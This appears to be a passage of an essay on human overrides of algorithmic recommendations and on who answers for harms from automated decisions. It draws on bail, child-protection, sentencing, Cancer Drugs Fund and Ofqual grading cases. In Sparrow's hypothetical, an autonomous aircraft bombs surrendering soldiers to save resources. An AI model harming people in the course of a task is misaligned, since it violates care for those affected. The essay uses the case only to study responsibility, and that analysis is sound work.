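American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Their simulations suggested that using the model to make these decisions could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates.

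Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To partly address this, the researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and identified which of them the model would have jailed. They could then compare the result with the records of stricter judges. But these judges never saw the model, so the study shows how much room they had for improvement and does not directly show what happens when a judge overrules a recommendation.

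Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who receive a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

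A judge might override a recommendation because she wants to release more people, which is a difference of values, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate her skill at prediction, the researchers compared the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime) among the people she released with the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so the researchers could use the records of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score to estimate how defendants whom other judges detained would have behaved.

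On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and in similar-looking cases, but made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

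The researchers also built a formula that predicted the judges' own decisions, much like Dawes's model of the judge. The weaker judges did worse than this formula and the stronger ones did better. So at least the stronger judges were adding something that a summary of their habits couldn't capture.

Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the good judges, which makes it hard to let only those judges override. The judges' experience and politics don't help identify them either. The one notable difference is that the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Public pressure doesn't seem to improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before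 the vote, with little change in misconduct.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, reports that showing a judge the risk score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have made them worse. The trial involved only one judge, who may have belonged to the talented minority, and it used a different scoring tool. Still, it suggests that the 90% figure may not hold for other cities and algorithms.

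### Calls about children at risk

Child-protection workers have also had to judge when a score was wrong. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The model gives each report a score from 1 to 20, and above a certain level of risk a worker needs a supervisor's permission not to investigate. After the county introduced the model in 2016, it discovered that a fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low.

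In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers did in 11,802 reports. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only around 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

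The workers were worse at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all the reports flagged as needing a supervisor's permission to drop, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The county's workers must have given the scores some weight, because the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool. But workers who ignored the scores and read the files would have produced much the same pattern. It also helped that the county's workers could look up the correct records and had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

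A decision can match a corrected score and still be bad, since the corrected score can be wrong too. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025) reports a more recent trial that measured what happened to 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, where small teams meet each morning to decide which families to investigate. A computer chose at random which families' scores the teams could see. The scores estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years.

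Among children whose scores the teams could see, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. An index of six hospital measures associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The overall number of investigations did not rise, and the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. They seem to have used the scores as a quick summary of each family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation.

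The model's inputs did not include the content of the new allegation. They were mainly earlier reports, so a child with no history could get a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse. Workers in this county therefore routinely had a decisive fact that the model lacked. They could also consider whether a visit would help a child, which is the best reason to spend an investigator's time, whereas a high score means only that the child is at risk.

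Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams using the score did better than decisions based on the score alone would have. The law ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided, so this comparison relies on simulations and is less secure than the rest of their case.

The trial weakens the idea that people mostly make a good formula's results worse, and it fits a wider pattern. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the system, and to hurt where the system was better.

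These studies support departures by officials who have found a mistake in the inputs or who know an important, checkable fact that the model was not given. They count against departures based on a general impression of the case, on facts the model has already weighed, or on a recent scandal involving someone else. An official who has only the model's data should expect her exceptions to make the predictions less accurate.

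### When the official has another aim

The bail results are unusually clear because the law lets judges detain people before trial only to prevent misconduct, so misconduct is a fair measure of their decisions. In sentencing, by contrast, judges may also consider how much blame an offender deserves and whether he can reform.

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences, and recommended the lowest-risk quarter for alternatives to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the recommendations affected sentences. People who just qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed the cutoff. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternatives. Overall, imprisonment for these offences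 did not fall, and there was no reliable sign that reoffending fell.

One reason was that the judges were lenient with young offenders. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so young offenders had high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. After judges began receiving the scores, young offenders' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

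A study that counts only reoffending will treat this leniency as an error. In an invented example, judges jail 100 older offenders instead of 100 younger ones with higher scores, and five more crimes follow. The full effect of their departure is

$$\text{change in value} = \text{change in measured aim} + w \times \text{change in omitted aim}$$

where *w* is the weight on the omitted aim. The study records the five crimes but leaves out the second term. A judge who thinks young people are less to blame may consider five crimes an acceptable price for keeping 100 of them out of jail. Someone can disagree with her about *w*, but nothing in the crime figures shows that she misjudged the risk. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the judges' pattern of departures "suggestive of alternative objectives", and estimate that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment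 at the cost of longer sentences for the young.

The measure can also be a poor guide to the aim it is supposed to represent. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that risk tools learn from arrests, which depend on where people live as well as on what they do. A judge who gives less weight to the record of a defendant from a heavily policed street may be right about the defendant's behaviour and still appear less accurate than the algorithm when researchers measure accuracy by arrests.

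However, an official can always justify a departure afterwards by inventing an aim that the recommendation omitted. A good way to check is to see whether the departures follow the pattern that the aim would produce. The Virginia judges' leniency towards the young passes this test, but their treatment of race doesn't. In the courts that responded most to the score, judges were more likely to spare white offenders with high scores than black offenders with the same scores, and no legitimate aim of sentencing explains that. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which also found that judges who used the tool appeared to discriminate against black offenders.

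Kleinberg and colleagues ran a similar check on bail decisions. They worried that judges might care about something other than missed court dates, such as violent crime, and found that their model could reduce violent crime too. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent crime, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. These results make it unlikely that the judges were doing well on some other reasonable aim, although no study can test every aim.

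### England's Cancer Drugs Fund

Politicians sometimes depart from a whole set of recommendations. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which drugs to pay for. It uses much the same measure as Oregon's first formula, the cost of each extra year of full health. In the early 2010s it normally rejected drugs that cost more than £20,000 to £30,000 per extra year of full health, though it accepted up to about £50,000 for some treatments at the end of life. These limits excluded several cancer drugs. The Conservatives promised during the 2010 election campaign to pay for them, and the new coalition government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund that autumn.

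The fund cost £416 million in 2014–15, against a budget of £280 million, and had spent about £1.3 billion by the time the government reformed it in 2016. The National Audit Office reported in *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015) that nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether the fund was helping patients live longer.

In *Do Patient Access Schemes for High-Cost Cancer Drugs Deliver Value to Society?* (2017), Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues therefore reviewed the clinical trials of the fund's drugs. In January 2015 the fund was paying for 47 uses of drugs, 26 of which NICE had rejected as poor value. Trials had shown that patients lived longer in only 18 of the 47, typically by about three months. Some of the other drugs may have delayed the disease or relieved symptoms, but only nine of the 47 uses met a European cancer society's standard for meaningful benefit.

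The money could also have paid for other care. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York compared spending and death rates across local health areas, and estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained one year of full health for about every £13,000 it spent. At that rate, £1.3 billion would have bought about 100,000 years of full health in ordinary care. If the fund's drugs cost £50,000 per year of full health, they provided about 26,000. These figures are rough, because Claxton's team had to make assumptions about how deaths relate to quality of life, and the comparison holds only if the money would otherwise have gone to the NHS. But a year of full health from ordinary care would have to cost almost four times as much as they estimated for the two totals to match.

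The fund's defenders could reply that this judges the departure by the measure the government had rejected. Ministers may have thought that a year of life matters more when someone has cancer, in which case the benefit to cancer patients justified the loss of health elsewhere. A government is entitled to hold that view, and Claxton's figures can't show that it is wrong.

In *Societal Views on NICE, Cancer Drugs Fund and Value-Based Pricing Criteria for Prioritising Medicines* (2013), Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes asked 4,118 British adults to divide a fixed budget between different kinds of patients. People were willing to give more to patients with severe diseases, but not to patients just because they had cancer. Ministers don't have to follow surveys, but these results make it harder to justify the fund by claiming that its aim reflected the public's values.

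The fund also did badly for the cancer patients it was meant to favour. In most of the uses it covered, no trial had shown that the drug prolonged life, and the same money might have helped more patients if spent on surgery or radiotherapy. Four drugs, in 18 uses, accounted for most of the applications. In January 2015 the fund dropped 13 of those uses because the evidence of benefit was too weak, although Aggarwal and colleagues found that the evidence had not changed since the fund approved them.

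Since 2016, NICE has decided which drugs enter the fund. The fund can pay for a promising drug for a limited period while doctors collect the missing evidence, and NICE then appraises the drug again.

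## What makes someone responsible for a recommended decision

The ministers who set up England's Cancer Drugs Fund were free not to, and they knew that NICE had rejected several of the drugs the fund would pay for. They therefore met the two conditions that philosophers usually set for blaming someone for a result. The *control condition* requires that the person could have affected whether the result came about. The *knowledge condition* requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists freedom to act as a separate condition, but other writers treat it as part of control.

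Someone who meets the conditions for responsibility deserves blame only if she also acted badly. A surgeon controls the knife and knows the risks, yet nobody should blame her just because a sensible operation failed.

### Following, departing and setting up the system

An official who follows a recommendation usually has control, because she could have refused it. She has less control if her superiors punish departures, or if she has only thirty seconds for each case. It is often harder to say whether she has enough knowledge. The Stanford entry describes American judges who relied on risk scores without fully understanding how the tool calculated them, partly because its method was a trade secret. But a judge can use a score responsibly without knowing the method, just as a doctor can use a thermometer she couldn't build. She needs to know what the score predicts, how often it is wrong and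 what it leaves out, and her ignorance of these things is a poor excuse if she never asked about them.

Trusting a system can seem reasonable at the time and still lead to disaster. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The captains of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian. They could have challenged the cruiser, but didn't because they thought its advanced Aegis tracking system gave its crew information they lacked. How much blame they deserve depends on how good their reasons were for trusting the system over their own evidence, and on how long they had to check.

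An official who departs from a recommendation will find it harder to plead ignorance, because she had the calculation as a warning. If a judge releases a defendant whom a risk-assessment tool recommended detaining, and he attacks somebody, she can't claim she was unaware of the risk. But if a clerk had confirmed to her that two of the arrests behind his score belonged to another man with the same name, she had a good reason to release him, and the attack was bad luck. If she had followed the score despite knowing about the error, she would deserve blame for jailing him.

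The people who set up the system control what the calculation counts and how it is used, though they don't decide individual cases. They often know what kinds of mistakes the system will make but not whom they will affect.

### Responsibility for earlier choices

Philosophers use *tracing* to connect an earlier choice to its later results. A drunk driver may lack the control to avoid hitting a cyclist, but we still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving home. A person is responsible for a result by tracing if she was responsible for an earlier choice, that choice led to the result, and she could reasonably have foreseen that it might lead to that kind of result.

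It is often unclear how closely the result must match what she could have foreseen. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas imagines a teenager called Jeff who deliberately makes himself obnoxious to become popular. Decades later, as a manager, Jeff doesn't notice that he is needlessly cruel to the employees he lays off. He couldn't have foreseen those layoffs at fifteen. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that he could have foreseen treating some people badly one day, and that this was enough.

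Boston's school committee was in a similar position when it voted for the district's criteria. Any member could have predicted that optimising citywide aims would give some families a timetable they couldn't manage, though none could have predicted that the Henderson School would get a 7:15 start. If Fischer and Tognazzini are right, the members were responsible for risking that kind of hardship, and the remaining question is whether they had a good enough reason to risk it. On a stricter view of foresight, they were responsible only for voting without seeing a timetable. Explaining the position of the district's staff doesn't require tracing, because they had the school-by-school times before publication, even if only for a few hours, and could have looked up the schools they had promised to protect.

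### The case for a responsibility gap

If nobody could have foreseen a harm even in broad terms, responsibility for it cannot be traced back to anyone. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this happens more and more often with machines that learn.

He wrote that we normally blame the operator for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. But sometimes we blame nobody, as when a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm and with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Suppose instead that the vehicle steers itself, and judges new ground by comparing it with pictures of ground it has already crossed. If it falls into a hole, no operator sent it there. The programmer can reply that the program was sound, and that the vehicle picked up the misleading experience after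 it reached Mars.

Matthias also gives the example of lifts in tall office buildings that use *reinforcement learning*, which means that their software improves by trial and error while in use. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software may learn to keep empty lifts waiting there, and afterwards it has to learn to stop. It can't adapt without making mistakes, so its makers have to allow them. If a lift leaves an executive stranded for half an hour and she misses an important meeting, the makers couldn't have predicted it. Matthias accepted that they might still be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But he thought programmers were turning from "coders", who can explain every line, into creators of "software organisms" whose behaviour they can't check. He argued that society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic,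 or accept a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which blame seems appropriate although no one meets the conditions for deserving it.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He argues that if the weapon really chooses its targets, the commander didn't control the choice, despite knowingly taking a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. Holding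 the machine responsible would require punishing it, and it can't suffer. Because he believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible for what they do. The comparison also shows where his argument is weakest. Many people would blame an officer more for a massacre if he had sent children to fight, because he knew he couldn't control them.

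Sparrow thinks the problem can arise even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire, using a display where software has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it may be unfair to blame the pilot. A minister with a month to read an appraisal doesn't have that excuse, but a caseworker who must clear sixty files in a day is closer to the pilot's position.

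In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher starts from people's desire to see wrongdoers punished. When a robot does serious harm, they may find nobody who deserves punishment. They might then pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the rule of law. Gogoshin (2024) lists this loss of trust among the main worries about such gaps. Danaher's argument is partly a prediction about how the public will react, and people can want to punish somebody even when nobody deserves it.

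Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has run several problems together. They distinguish four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A car crash that no driver, maker or regulator could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | A doctor who can't tell a patient how software reached the diagnosis |
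| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body | An agency whose contractor won't disclose how its program works |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A manager who thinks the social effects of her product are not her concern |

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that this gap predates learning machines, because large bureaucracies and companies had long caused harms for which no individual deserved blame. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a related proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups whose members judge options, such as job candidates, by several criteria. If such a group's procedure never leaves a gap and never splits responsibility into fragments, it must let one member dictate the result.

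Separating the four gaps is useful because a government can close one and leave another open. Publishing a program's code may help citizens get an explanation without making anyone blameworthy. An office can have a gap in active responsibility even without software that learns, because nobody has the job of checking a timetable against the district's promises.

### Doubts about the gap

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that if we can trace a harm to a person, somebody is responsible. If we can't, and the machine cannot deserve blame, the demand for a culprit is mistaken, as it would be after an earthquake.

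Tigard is right that a victim's wish to blame somebody doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. But harms that nobody is to blame for are still a practical worry because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, people who can count on a legitimate excuse have less incentive to prevent harm. Earthquakes don't raise this problem, since blame has no effect on how often they happen. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate repeats an older one about the importance of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, which seems a fair description of the disagreement with Tigard.

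Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects Sparrow's claim that commanders have no control over what autonomous weapons do. A commander can be responsible for what her soldiers do because she is in command, even though she doesn't pull their triggers. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise uses the military chain of command to determine who is responsible. The head of a welfare department who lets a program refuse claims is in much the same position, because she decides whether it runs, which claims it handles and when to switch it off.

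This reply depends on how much control blame requires. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the gap argument for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and stresses that neither users nor developers have complete control over them. But complete control is too strict a standard, since we blame dog owners for letting an aggressive dog off the lead even though they don't have complete control over it.

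In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say more clearly when the gaps occur and why they would be so bad. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had already accepted that some will occur. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable care, and we still build them. Simpson and Müller argue that society should reduce both the total risk from a technology and the risk to each person, and should tolerate only the failures that engineers can't prevent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas the dispute about AI is largely about what reasonable care should mean.

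In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there is no responsibility gap, because harms from machines are either nobody's fault or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think we should worry instead about a *control gap*, where a machine falls short of the control a responsible agent would exercise and is therefore more dangerous than is morally acceptable. This advice is useful to a government, which can reduce a control gap before anyone gets hurt, but less useful to someone who has already been harmed by an acceptably safe system and wants to know who will answer for it.

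*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that all responsibility stays with people, because a system that can't bear responsibility doesn't take any away from them. On this view, designers must answer for how they build the system, organisations for where they use it, and operators for checking its output. These are good duties to assign, but Matthias's problem concerns harms that happen even when everyone has done their duty. Responsibility may also not stay with people in practice, even if it ought to. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that autonomous agents could make it so diffuse that it loses its force.

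### A written formula and a learned one

The gap argument is weak when people have written the objective by hand. Boston's designers couldn't predict their timetable any more than Matthias's lift makers could predict where the lifts would wait. But they could read every term in the formula, and they could check the timetable and correct it before it affected anyone. To find out why the Henderson got 7:15, they could have moved it back to 8:30, run the program again and seen which aims were met less well.

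Suppose a welfare department uses a system that learns from past cases and decides 100,000 claims a year without human review. Tests show that it wrongly refuses 1% of claimants, compared with 2% when clerks decided. The minister who approves it knows that about 1,000 people a year will wrongly be refused benefits, although she can't know which people.

Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind too quickly, at least for public policy. He thinks they don't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't fail. But the minister knowingly accepts about 1,000 wrongful refusals, just as she would knowingly accept some deaths by setting a speed limit. She can defend herself by pointing out that the clerks would have made 2,000 such mistakes, but she can also fairly be asked why the people refused have no quick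 way to appeal.

Suppose next that the system keeps learning while in use. Investigators catch a gang that made false claims from newly rented flats. The system learns from these cases and begins to refuse nearly everyone who has recently moved house. Careful testing had given no sign that this would happen. For the families refused in the first week, the gap argument is strong, because nobody could have predicted the mistake or stopped it in time. The argument gets weaker with every week of complaints, because a careful department would eventually have noticed.

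Someone may be to blame even in the first week, if foreseeing the harm in broad terms is enough. The minister could have foreseen that a system that keeps learning might learn something false, and she could have required engineers to test each update before it took effect. Whether a gap exists may therefore depend, as with Jeff's layoffs, on how precisely someone must be able to foresee a harm. If the department had good evidence that continuous learning was safer than the alternatives, and had watched the system closely, it would be hard to say that anyone did wrong.

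Even for learned systems, people usually write the reward that the system learns to maximise. An essay published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that if programmers knowingly give a weapon a reward that encourages it to kill civilians who get in its way, they are responsible for the killings and there is no responsibility gap. Likewise, a department that rewards its system for saving money can't plausibly call wrongful refusals unforeseeable.

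If the learned system only advises, an official can check the file and catch some of the system's mistakes, so a gap in culpability is less likely. She may still be unable to explain the recommendation to the claimant. If nobody can interpret the system, that problem can continue long after the department has found out who was at fault.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame him, but we would think badly of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Several philosophers have used cases like this to argue that people can have duties to put things right even when they don't deserve blame.

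Trystan Goetze compares responsibility for computer systems to parents' responsibility for their children in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Parents can't fully control or predict what their children do, yet we expect them to apologise for a window their child breaks and help to repair it. Goetze explains this by *moral entanglement*, a relationship so close to someone's identity that it is unclear where her own agency ends. Being a software developer, like being a parent, is part of who someone is. On this view, the people who build or use a system should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and correct them. If they can't explain its decisions, they should replace the system.

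In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility just by saying so, as they can give permission by consenting. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects this but thinks people can make themselves *answerable*, before or after the harm, so that they owe the victims a response.

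Kiener's limit seems right. If the welfare minister isn't at fault, punishing her would be unjust even if she had agreed to it, but she can still owe the refused families an explanation and the money they were denied. Goetze's account is less convincing for a junior programmer, who may feel little connection to a system she worked on for a month and has no power to change. It fits the minister better, because she acts in the state's name and controls the budget for putting things right. It would also help to choose, before the system is introduced, who will answer for its failures, so that this doesn't depend on someone volunteering afterwards.

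Taking responsibility may become an easy substitute for having it. A minister who says she takes full responsibility may hope people will stop asking whether she ignored a warning. Her statement can add to her obligations, but people should still ask who was at fault.

### Handing over tragic choices

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having. He focuses on *tragic choices*, in which obligations conflict and none clearly outweighs the others, so any choice leaves a moral remainder. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Public bodies face such choices whenever they divide scarce money between people who all have a claim to it.

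People sometimes cope with hard choices by persuading themselves that they have sacrificed nothing. Others accept the choice as theirs and live with the guilt, and with blame that is often unfair because there was no right answer. Others get somebody else to decide, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator to divide a field, but then the burden falls on that person. Danaher's example is the content moderators who look at traumatising posts so that other Facebook users don't have to. A machine could decide without suffering, but he argues that we get this benefit only if we also stop looking for a person to hold responsible, which means accepting a gap in responsibility.

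He limits his claim to tragic choices and to systems that reliably weigh the competing considerations. He accepts that people who delegate too much may lose practice in making moral decisions.

One objection is that a lottery would do the same job with fewer resources. Danaher agrees that drawing lots may be best for three sailors on a sinking raft, but a hospital budget involves many claims of different strengths, and we want a method that weighs them.

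Ezio Di Nucci raises a more serious objection. If hospital managers divide their budget themselves and the result is bad, they are responsible. It is hard to see why choosing a machine to divide it should make them less responsible. Danaher replies that deciding to delegate a choice can be blameless even if making that choice is not. He adds that people shouldn't bear responsibility for the outcomes of tragic choices. But if that is true, the managers could escape blame without a machine if the public judged them more fairly.

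People can also use delegation to obscure their own responsibility, by attributing a decision to a system. Alan Rubel and colleagues call this *agency laundering*. In their example, Facebook pointed to the complexity of its advertising system after the system had helped to target antisemitic adverts. As a safeguard, Danaher proposes that before anyone delegates a choice, people openly discuss whether it really is tragic and whether delegating it is worth the loss of human agency. He also suggests that if the system does unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable.

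Finally, writing an objective function can make it harder to avoid facing a tragic choice. Someone has to enter a price for a death avoided, and can no longer pretend that every claim got its due. Danaher concedes this for some designs, but says engineers could instead build a system that doesn't reveal how it balances the claims. Such a system would be a bad choice for a public body. Someone would still have chosen its training data and reward, and the people who lost couldn't find out what had outweighed their claims. It would also remove the reluctance that Williams valued in politicians.

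Danaher's argument works better for staff who apply a policy than for those who make it. Oregon's list spared doctors from deciding at the bedside whose care was worth the money, but the legislature was still responsible for the list's cutoff. A program could do the same for nurses or housing officers, who usually have little say over how much there is to share out.

### Whether a machine could be responsible

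Sparrow argues against blaming machines because they can't suffer, which he considers necessary for punishment. Goetze is confident that no existing computer has the kinds of knowledge and control that responsibility requires. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that the law doesn't hold an AI system responsible either, because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* bases its case on how optimising systems work. An agent that responds to norms must be able to stop when something is forbidden, however much it would gain by going on. A system that only maximises a score can't do this. But stopping can't be enough for responsibility, since a program with an ordinary constraint also rejects a forbidden option, whatever its score. A responsible person also understands why the option is forbidden, and can recognise a case that the people who wrote the rule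 never thought of.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders disagree with the usual view. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that a program can be a moral agent, even without feelings or intentions, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct prompting and adapts its own rules. People can respond to its bad acts by modifying or deleting it, but Floridi and Sanders don't call it responsible in the full sense. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) groups them with Mark Coeckelbergh as supporters of theories that don't put humans at the centre. It also cites research by Noh showing that ordinary people spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems, though people may be wrong to do so. Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, but he also thinks that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines.

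Christian List compares certain AI systems to companies and other *group agents*. We hold a company responsible for a decision even if no single employee deserves the blame, so we might hold an AI system responsible in a similar way. But a company has money to compensate its victims, and its managers and owners suffer when it has to pay. The welfare department's program owns nothing. If a court fined it, the department would have to pay the fine from the same budget that funds the benefits.

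## How responsibility is divided and blame is shifted

Punishing a program achieves little, so people harmed by a decision that followed its recommendation usually look for a person to blame. They often find several, each with a reason to blame another. This happened in England in August 2020, when a statistical model helped set the exam grades of hundreds of thousands of teenagers.

The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, expected teachers to be generous and used a model to bring the grades into line with earlier years. The A-level results, on which university places depended, came out on 13 August, and almost 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Protesters in Westminster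 chanted "Fuck the algorithm". On 17 August the government let pupils have their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

### The people behind one grade

In classes of more than about 15, the model ignored the teachers' grades and kept only their ranking. It first calculated what share of the class should get each grade *k*:

$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

Here *C<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the same subject in recent years. Pupils' results in earlier exams would predict a share of *q<sub>k</sub>* for this year's class and *p<sub>k</sub>* for the classes before it, and *r* is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were available. Pupils then received the grades in order of rank.

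A gifted pupil might be in a chemistry class of 20 at a school where nobody has recently got an A*. This year's class did slightly better in earlier exams than previous classes, so *q* is 5% for an A* and *p* is 4%. If *r* is 1, the formula gives an A* to 1% of the class, or a fifth of a pupil, so she will normally get an A at best, whatever her teacher thinks of her.

Many people had a part in her grade:

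| Who | What they controlled | What they could know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The 2009 law that set up Ofqual and told it to have regard to ministers' instructions on policy | That a minister and the regulator might disagree |
| Gavin Williamson, the education secretary | The cancellation of exams, and an instruction to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years | That many of the teachers' grades would have to come down |
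| Ofqual's leaders | Which method to approve, and whether to object to the instruction | How often the method went wrong in tests |
| Ofqual's statisticians | The formula, the data and the rule for small classes | Which kinds of pupil were likely to lose |
| The exam boards | Running the model and issuing results | Each pupil's grade, shortly before publication |
| Teachers | The proposed grades and the ranking | How good the pupil was, but not what grade she would get |

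Most of the trouble could be foreseen without understanding the formula. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% to about 38%, and the model held it to about 28%. Roughly 10 in every 100 entries therefore had to drop from an A or A* to a B or lower, whoever wrote the formula. The formula mainly determined which pupils were affected.

The rule for small classes, for example, favoured private schools. A school's past results don't reliably predict the grades of a class of five, so Ofqual used teachers' grades for classes that small and combined them with past results for classes of up to about 15. Small classes are more common in private schools, where the share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points in comprehensives.

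### Many hands

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of finding who is responsible for an outcome when many people contributed to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and rejected the usual solutions. If the person at the top answers for everything, Williamson is responsible for a rule about small classes that he didn't write. If the whole organisation is responsible, the junior analyst is as much to blame as the minister, and no individual has much reason to act differently next time.

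Thompson would ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and met the usual conditions of control and knowledge. By this test, an official can't excuse signing an order by saying that somebody else would have signed it. An adviser can't disown a policy just because the minister was free to reject her advice, if she had good reason to expect that he would take it.

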